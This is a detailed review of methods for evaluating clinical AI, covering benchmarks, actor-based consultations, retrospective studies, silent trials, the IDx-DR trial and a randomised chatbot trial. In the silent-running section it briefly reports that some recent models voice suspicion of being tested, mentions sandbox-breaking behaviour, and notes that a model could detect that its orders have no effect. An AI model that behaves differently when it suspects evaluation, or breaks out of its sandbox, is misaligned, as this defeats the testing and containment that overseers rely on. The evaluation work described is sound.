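HealthBench scores replies to written conversations, many of them invented. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since expanded to cover models from 2026) is instead based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Physicians picked 149 candidates from a database of 4,356, altered details to hide the patients' identities, and kept 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve both the case and its recommendations.

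Each case has its own list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, good and bad, which the researchers reduced to 4,249 by merging duplicates. Three physicians from a panel of 29, all board-certified and 23 of them specialists, independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

- **7 to 9:** the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
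- **4 to 6:** the action is optional or uncertain.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not take the action, and recommending it is an error of commission.

A rating's distance from 5 indicates how much harm the error could do. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Their ratings of the clearly right and clearly wrong actions fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time.

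One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose is in two weeks and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction. This main recommendation was dangerous, although the answer was fluent and included careful monitoring.

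Among 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, which is worrying because a doctor can notice a bad recommendation by reading it, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission.

Some of these omissions partly reflect how the test defines a complete answer. The grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, which a system may not have treated as part of the question. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues say their rates describe this set of cases and should not be read as rates of harm in practice. The rates do show what could happen if a doctor followed the answer without adding anything.

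The model grader has a narrower task than the physicians. It picks out the actions in an answer and matches them to the list, and a second model reviews the result. Its agreement with 1,410 decisions by three physicians was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. This is good evidence that the grader can tell whether an answer recommends holding the drug, but it relies entirely on the panel's judgment of whether holding the drug is right.

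NOHARM's overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because nearby values produced almost the same ranking of models, not because a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The benchmark also includes ten variants of each case, with added or changed details that shouldn't affect the advice. All the models did worse on these. The variants reveal this weakness but, like repeated runs, add little to the effective sample size. Results on versions of the same case correlate at 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much statistical information as roughly 120 to 180 independent cases.

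### General models against clinical tools

In NOHARM, the clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, did better as a group than the four best general models. Vishwanath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their *Nature Medicine* paper, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in three stages: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items, and 100 questions that physicians had asked a general-purpose model at work. In the last stage, 12 US clinicians gave 1,800 ratings of the answers without knowing which system had written them.

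According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and apologise. OpenEvidence has an obvious interest of its own, but its complaint about methods deserves an answer. The first two stages are the easiest to criticise. EMARKETER notes the risk of contamination and points out that OpenAI, which makes one of the models tested, created HealthBench.

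The clinicians' blinded ratings are harder to dismiss, but the choice of questions may have affected them. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post from a company in the same market, describes a rival preprint that used questions from OpenEvidence's users and found OpenEvidence ahead on all five measures. Doctors probably ask each tool the questions they expect it to answer well, so a sample from one tool's users may favour that tool.

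Results also depend on the instructions given to the systems. In NOHARM, asking for a complete plan improved the general models' answers and made the clinical tools' answers worse, probably because the tools already contain detailed instructions. The clinical tools stayed ahead either way, but testing with only one set of instructions could easily give a misleading estimate of the gap. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of system would learn more by collecting a few hundred questions from its own doctors, whichever tool they normally use, and having its own specialists mark the answers blind.

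### Consultations with actors

None of these tests requires the system to take a history. Google's AMIE is a language model system for diagnostic conversations. Its developers, Tao Tu and colleagues, tested it in an OSCE-style study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025). Actors played patients in 159 scenarios, and each had two consultations by text chat, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialists graded the transcripts and the diagnoses. They rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate.

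The doctors were at a disadvantage because primary care physicians rarely diagnose strangers by typing, and they couldn't see or examine anyone. The format was normal for AMIE, which can only type. AMIE also wrote longer messages, which may have seemed more thorough or caring. The study is strong evidence that AMIE can take a history by text, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a doctor in a consulting room.

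Later studies removed some of these limits. Khaled Saab and colleagues let the actors send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, and AMIE again did better than primary care physicians on most measures. Anil Palepu and colleagues extended the scenarios over several visits, so AMIE had to adjust treatment as well as diagnose. Specialists judged its management plans at least as good as those of 21 physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) has since tested AMIE with real patients in a primary care clinic.

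### Puzzle cases, one step at a time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, examines whether a system orders the right tests as well as whether it reaches the right diagnosis. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give one final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying that none was available would hint that the player was investigating the wrong thing.

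Another model, o3, judges the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper options, and the last checks for mistakes. The 2025 preprint reports results with o3 as the underlying model.

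| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference material | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians comes from o3, which scored 78.6% without any panel. The panel mainly saved money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests, and reached the diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

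The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists who might have referred many of these patients to a specialist in practice. They couldn't use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues. The researchers had good reason to ban searches, since the cases are online, but the ban took away tools that doctors use every day. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) called the contest between AI and doctors "the wrong question" in *AI vs doctors*.

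The peer-reviewed version partly answers this criticism. It appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, generalists without reference material 22%, and generalists with textbooks and internet search 36%. On a set of US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 61 percentage points to 47 when doctors had their usual references, and to 33 on the emergency cases. The lead is still very large, but nobody has yet compared the system with a team of specialists.

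The gatekeeper is another possible weakness, because it has access to the diagnosis and might reveal it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with leaks in up to 0.6% of replies. A physician made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate leaks would affect about 8% of cases, which is too few to explain a gap of this size.

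Counting only final diagnoses can also hide poor reasoning. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Rao and colleagues of 21 models, which did best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing the possibilities early on. The models tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon. A system can recover from this mistake in a test that keeps supplying evidence until the system stops, but in an emergency department it may have sent the patient home by then.

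### Actors and puzzles are unusual patients

An actor playing a patient has learned a script with one illness and a clear story, while a real patient may have three illnesses, forget a tablet, or mention chest pain only when leaving. Actors also answer the question they are asked and don't stop typing halfway through because a child is crying. Scriptwriters can add some of these difficulties, but only those they think of. Computer programs that simulate patients have similar problems, and they also behave differently from people using a chatbot for themselves.

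The journal chose its published puzzle cases because they were hard and instructive, and in every one the doctors eventually found out what was wrong. None of the patients was healthy or had symptoms that went away on their own, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses diseases that aren't there.

A system that readily suspects rare diseases would look highly skilled on the puzzle cases but could raise many false alarms in a clinic. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease. A system that catches every case but also suspects the disease in 2% of the other patients will raise about 20 false alarms for each real case. Each false alarm may lead to a scan or a biopsy.

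The puzzles are therefore harder than ordinary practice for a doctor who sees mostly common illnesses, but in some ways easier for a system trained on text about almost every disease. Results from either kind of test are weak evidence of how often a system would be right about the next 1,000 people who walk into a clinic.

### What graders get wrong

Experts disagree less when they have a better rubric. Jiang and colleagues describe this pattern in IDEA, a tool for grading the reasoning in doctors' notes. Agreement between raters on its main scores was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on a revised version reached 0.84. So some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions, which testers can fix. The rest may reflect real uncertainty about what to do, and testers who force raters to agree will hide that uncertainty.

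When language models grade without a detailed rubric, they can agree with each other barely more than by chance. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which different models scored the same answers. Each model was consistent with itself, but agreement between them was about 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance. NOHARM's graders agreed much better because they only had to find particular actions in a text. *No-Harm-Jury* itself uses a panel of models, which made 99,715 scoring decisions on 2,849 medical answers, and cites evidence that a varied panel does better than one large model. A panel averages out the models' individual quirks, but it can't remove a mistake they all make.

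Graders may also reward length. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of it. Two of the three model graders they tried preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and the third, GPT-4, did so about 9% of the time. These models are old, but the test is easy to repeat with a current grader. When NOHARM's researchers penalised long answers, the ranking of models hardly changed, so length probably doesn't explain their results. Human graders can also favour longer answers, and nobody adjusted the specialists' ratings of AMIE's longer messages for length.

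It is a more serious problem if the grader misses the same things as the system. In Microsoft's test, o3 judged diagnoses that MAI-DxO had reached using o3. The grader was given the published diagnosis, which limits the risk, and physicians who regraded 112 diagnoses disagreed with it on only five. It had been too strict in four of those. NOHARM tried graders from different companies, and Claude and Gemini still ranked OpenAI's models highest, so favouritism by an OpenAI grader doesn't explain that result. But language models also proposed the actions on NOHARM's lists. If all eight models missed an important action, it may be missing from the rubric, and no system would lose points for omitting it.

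### When experts can no longer improve the answer

HealthBench also asked physicians to write the best replies they could. Some saw several models' replies first and could build on them. Their versions scored higher than the models' replies when the models were from September 2024, but not when they were from April 2025.

It isn't clear why. The newer replies may have been better than anything these physicians could write. The physicians may also have made improvements that earned no points under the rubric, or been reluctant to rewrite something that already looked good. The scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because the rubric also came from physicians.

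NOHARM suggests that doctors can still contribute on harder questions. Generalists who answered its cases scored below many of the AI systems, even when they had an AI assistant. But if they had kept their own plans and added everything the assistant suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than the assistant's, because the doctors and the assistant had missed different things.

A system that is better than its graders will lose marks when it is right and they are wrong. Suppose the experts' answers are wrong in 10% of cases. A perfect system would score 90%, while one that copied every expert mistake would score 100%. Such a test is still good at catching systems much worse than the experts, but it can't identify the best ones.

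Experts can often check parts of an answer even when they couldn't have written a better one. A cardiologist who didn't think of a rare diagnosis can still confirm that the blood test supports it, or find that the guideline the system cites doesn't exist. A second AI system could help by pointing out possible errors for the expert to examine. In NOHARM, having one company's model review another's answer worked better than having a model review its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The reviewing system doesn't need to be trustworthy if the expert can verify each objection, but errors that both miss will still get through.

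### Remedies and their cost

Blinding is the easiest protection against biased grading. Graders who don't know which answers came from a machine can't deliberately favour one side, though they may guess from the style. Evaluators can also rewrite all the answers in a common format, but this takes time and may add or remove content. It is the wrong choice if the test should also measure style, as it should when the reader is a frightened patient.

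Using several raters reduces random disagreement. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.53, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.77, by the formula that examiners use for adding cases. But rating takes a lot of time. NOHARM's 100 cases required 12,747 ratings, which would take physicians more than 200 hours at one minute each. Those ratings can be reused for new models because the physicians rated possible actions rather than particular answers. The 12 clinicians in Vishwanath's study rated the models' actual answers, which captures qualities that a list prepared in advance would miss, but clinicians have to rate the answers again for every new version. Extra raters also don't correct errors they all share, such as something false they all learned in medical school.

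Evaluators should settle on a rubric before they see the answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that early results will reveal flaws in it. They advise keeping the original scores, regrading every affected answer under the new rules, and then testing the revised rubric on new cases. This requires another set of cases, but otherwise a developer could adjust the rubric until its own system scored highest.

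Only a reference standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy, a later scan or what eventually happened to the patient, can correct mistakes that the experts share. Microsoft's test comes close, since the published diagnoses usually came from a long investigation. Such a standard takes months or years to collect, and it leaves out patients whose illness nobody ever explained. It also works much better for diagnosis than for treatment. If the woman with melanoma stops nivolumab and survives, her record won't show what would have happened if she had taken the next dose.

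## Tests on real cases whose answers are not acted on

An evaluator can test a system on real patients' data without using its answers in their care, which avoids the artificiality of actors and puzzle cases. Researchers seldom do this. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a January 2026 report by ARISE, a research network at Stanford and Harvard, which cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Only 5% of the studies used real patient data, while nearly half used examination-style questions.

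Testers can run the system on past records, run it silently on live cases, or recruit patients and give each an independent test for the disease. Each design is closer to real use than the one before it, and costs more.

### Past records

Past records are easy to test on because the care is over and the outcome is often known. A hospital's private records are also much less likely than published cases to be in a model's training data.

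*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 emergency department patients at a large Boston hospital, chosen at random from two weeks of admissions. o1 and two senior internal medicine physicians read the text that staff had recorded by each of three points: the nurse's triage, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. For each point, they each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail.

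Two other physicians had already read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out the abbreviations, so that style wouldn't reveal the author. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

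| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The study had only 76 patients, so o1's lead over the better physician amounts to nine patients at triage and two at admission. The researchers found significant differences at the first two points but not at the third. The grading was also fairly noisy, since the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

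Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency study a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and naming the disease is often less important. The study used only text, whereas a doctor in the room can see how distressed the patient is. In a separate experiment on teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. Newer models have replaced o1, and the researchers expect them to do at least as well.

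The study is also limited because it included only patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital. As with the puzzle cases, it therefore can't measure false alarms in people with harmless complaints. It also can't show whether o1 would have caught patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. The word "superhuman" appears in the preprint's title but not in the *Science* version. Brodeur also helped lead the ARISE report, which warns that results like these often depend on how narrowly researchers frame the problem.

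### Records that already contain the doctor's thinking

A medical record contains what a doctor thought worth writing down. If the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, the notes will probably mention the swollen calf and the recent long flight, and the order for a scan is also a clue. In the Boston study, the text at the second point included the emergency doctor's reasoning, and at the third it included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. A system could do well at these points by agreeing with the doctor.

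Comparing o1 with the two physicians is still fair, because they read the same notes. But o1 would probably score below 81.6% if it had to gather the facts itself. The triage result is harder to attribute to doctors' notes, because no doctor had written anything yet, although the nurse had entered a presumptive diagnosis. Testers can measure how much a system relies on the doctor's conclusions by deleting them from the record and running the case again.

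In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 past admissions at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

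According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two figures differ because the two teams defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also used antibiotics as an input. If a patient is on antibiotics, the doctor usually already suspects an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, since a warning at that stage may be correct but is of little use.

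The model also raised many false alarms. Out of every 1,000 admissions, about 70 patients had sepsis and the model raised an alert for about 180. Only about 22 of those alerts (12%) were for patients who had sepsis, so the model missed about two-thirds of the cases. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, the group that stood to gain most from a warning.

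Michigan's result doesn't hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic has since released a second version, which Wong and colleagues tested on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old model in all four. But when set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it raised 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

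### Diagnoses nobody looked for

Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients who had received antibiotics and a test for infection, such as a blood culture. They therefore counted patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. Epidemiologists call this verification bias, and it affects any test whose reference diagnoses come from ordinary care.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot in the lung. Doctors scan 200 of the 1,000 and find 40 patients with clots, while the other ten with clots go home undiagnosed. Judged against the doctors' diagnoses, a system that flags the same 40 patients appears to catch every clot, although it misses a fifth of them. A better system that flags all 50 appears to raise ten false alarms.

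Testers can reduce this bias by following up every patient for a few weeks, including those nobody suspected of having the disease. The Boston researchers did part of this by reading the records of later visits. Follow-up misses people who recover without a diagnosis or go to another hospital. If the reference test is harmless, testers can also give it to a random sample of the patients whom neither the doctors nor the system flagged, to estimate how many cases both are missing.

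### Silent running

Hospitals also call silent running a silent trial or a shadow evaluation, because staff never see the system's output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on how AI performs as a major gap in knowledge.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) notes that a live feed exposes the system to the hospital's actual mix of patients and to variation in how staff and equipment capture the data. Researchers usually tidy past records before using them, but on a live feed a blood result may arrive an hour late or not at all, and the system has to work with the data available.

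*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. If the hospital had gone straight from development to live use, doctors would have received worthless predictions. The developers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left-sided and right-sided blockages, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. They needed new cases because a model repaired using one set of patients tends to look good on that set.

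Silent running also stops the system from changing the outcomes that testers use to judge it. If a live alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert is then counted as correct. If a warning instead leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that this can make a successful model appear to get worse. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version with its alerts switched on and acknowledge that this may have inflated its accuracy. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

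Silent trials have no standard length. After the four health systems switched to Epic's second version, the old one ran silently for study periods of two to 17 months. The number of relevant cases is a better guide than the number of months. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of patients with a disease requires 300 patients who have it. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four, had about 270 visits a day, so it would take about 18 months to see that many patients with a disease that affects 1 in 500. For sepsis, which was about ten times as common there, it would take less than two months, though a trial that short would miss seasonal changes.

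Published silent trials are uncommon. El Arab and colleagues searched for studies of clinical AI after its development and included only 18, only a few of which involved silent running. In one of these, a model that helped doctors decide who needed a blood culture remained accurate when hospital conditions changed. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists the strongest published evidence for commercial systems that analyse eye images. The strongest evidence for two of them, SELENA+ and Medios AI, was a silent trial, and at least four others had been tested only on past data. Hospitals may run silent trials without publishing them, but Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally.

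Published trials vary widely in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review that found no formal guidelines for running them. Some trials reported measures that were of no use to clinicians, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. That seems reasonable for systems that make predictions from records, since the trials pose very low risk to patients and a failure like the kidney model's would be hard to spot any other way.

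Silent running, like the use of unannounced actors in Bihar, captures ordinary conduct. The system gets the same records it would get in use, with nothing to mark them as a test, and the clinicians behave normally because they never see the output. Some recent AI models voice suspicion of being tested, which makes their behaviour in use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). A silent trial gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, although a model that places orders might detect that none take effect.

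A silent trial can't test a chatbot that takes a history, because the patient has to answer its questions. Nor can a silent trial show whether doctors would follow a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. That requires a trial in which doctors see the advice. The reference diagnoses also still come from ordinary care, so verification bias remains.

### A trial with its own reference standard

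The 2018 trial of IDx-DR avoided most of that bias by giving the reference test to everyone. IDx-DR checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It works from four photographs and reports one of three results, with no doctor checking the answer: more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or images too poor to judge. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The clinics' own staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

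Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scans that measure swelling in the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the system's results, and the majority grade was used. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial. To prevent interference from IDx, an outside company locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the system and the results until the data were final.

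The researchers had also fixed the pass marks in advance, with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They aimed for a sensitivity of 85%, meaning the system would catch 85% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 82.5%, meaning it would clear 82.5% of people without it. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

| | Minimum to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
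|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial succeeded, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first medical AI allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician. The system caught 173 of the 198 people with the disease, or 87%. The confidence interval extends below the 85% target, so the evidence on sensitivity is slightly weaker than that figure suggests. The 173 included all 16 people with the most advanced form, but with so few cases, the system could still miss up to 17% of such patients.

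Some participants had no usable reference result, so the system's errors on them could have been missed. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore calculated a worst case in which the system was wrong about all 40 people without a completed reading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but both still exceeded the minimum. Few studies of medical AI report such a check, although it is easy to do.

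An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Part of the drop came from the less experienced photographers, but much of it probably came from the better reference standard. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same photographs that the system saw, so neither could be marked wrong for missing damage outside the frame. The trial's reference photographs covered more than twice the area. Even with these, the readers spotted swelling at the centre of the retina in only six of the 19 people whose scans showed it.

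### Why a narrow task is easier to verify

IDx-DR checks only whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which leaves visible signs in the eye at the time of the test. A better method of finding those signs already existed, and it was safe enough to use on every participant. By contrast, testers could not give 900 people a brain biopsy to check a system that diagnoses tumours. The IDx-DR result also shows whether to refer the patient, because people with more than mild retinopathy need to see an eye specialist. A system like o1 in the emergency department may have to consider hundreds of diseases that need different reference tests, and some of them have no good test. Testers could check a few dangerous diagnoses the way Abràmoff and colleagues checked retinopathy, but success on those would be little evidence of competence on the rest.

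Even for retinopathy, the result depends on which definition testers use. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study of patients with type 2 diabetes in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the patients under a European scheme and 68% when they graded the same patients under an international one.

Working conditions also affect how often a system gives a result. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. 63.4% of them got a result, compared with 96.1% of the trial participants who had a completed reference reading. The German team never dilated patients' pupils or retook photographs that the system had rejected. Staff in the trial could do both, and about a quarter of participants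 needed dilating drops. The lower figure therefore mostly reflects how the hospital used the system, but a clinic that plans to skip the drops should expect a similar one.

When the system did give the German patients a grade, it rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist's examination in 41% of cases and less severe in 5%. Some of the higher grades may have been right. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught only 33% to 73% of the disease that the stricter photographic standard revealed. But ophthalmologists who graded the same German photographs also gave lower grades than the system in 44% of cases, so disease missed during the examinations is unlikely to explain all of the system's higher grades.

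A narrow test also leaves out conditions the system was not built to find. Six people in the 2018 trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. The trial did not count these cases as errors, because IDx-DR is not meant to detect glaucoma, but a patient told the test was negative may well skip the eye examination that would have found it.

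## Randomised trials with patients and clinicians

A silent trial can show that a system would have given good advice, but patients benefit only if someone acts on it. To measure that benefit, researchers have to compare people who have the system with similar people who don't. Hospitals that buy an AI system may also have more money or staff than those that don't, and a hospital's results may be better after installation than before just because the flu season has ended. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system, so the two groups differ in everything else only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

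A randomised trial measures the effect of giving particular people access to the system, compared with what they would have done without it. Even an excellent system has no effect if doctors ignore it or already do just as well on their own. People who have nothing better can still benefit from a mediocre one.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of 1,298 online participants chosen to match the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial, including one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a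 control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Most of the figures below come from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and the figure for chatbot users' choice of action comes from Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
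|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | at most 34.5% | under 44% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | no worse than chatbot users |

The models had the doctors' full description of the case when tested alone, but in the trial they had only what participants typed. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the diagnosis. Some failures came from the models themselves, as when GPT-4o treated one description as an emergency and a nearly identical one as a minor headache. The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions on average. Participants adopted about 1.3 of them, and only about a third of those they adopted were correct.

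When given the full description, the models nearly always identified a relevant condition, so most of the loss in identifying conditions happened in the conversation. But even with that description, they chose the right action only 56% of the time on average, so better communication alone would not have made their advice on what to do reliable.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. According to The Decoder, these simulated users did better than the real ones and behaved differently. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that real people frequently left out relevant information, unlike the simulated patients often used in tests. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients is therefore likely to overestimate how much it will help real ones.

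Doctors draw out missing details by taking a history, and this can be enough to diagnose most patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) points out that the participants were not ill. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts without consulting a script and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. The experiment could therefore have made chatbots look worse or better than they are in ordinary use. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the instructions that companies add to their consumer chatbots, and did not include models that reason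 before answering.

All three models are now old, and no repeat of the experiment with current ones appears to have been published. Most later studies have tested newer models alone. Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested ChatGPT models up to GPT-5.2 on whether to seek care, and left the effect on users' decisions to future studies. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, describes a test in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that this figure came from only four written cases. Its researchers gave the same four cases to six recent models, which underestimated the urgency between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on the format of the test. A registered trial described on the website Syfrah is closer to a repeat,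 since members of the public use either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses.

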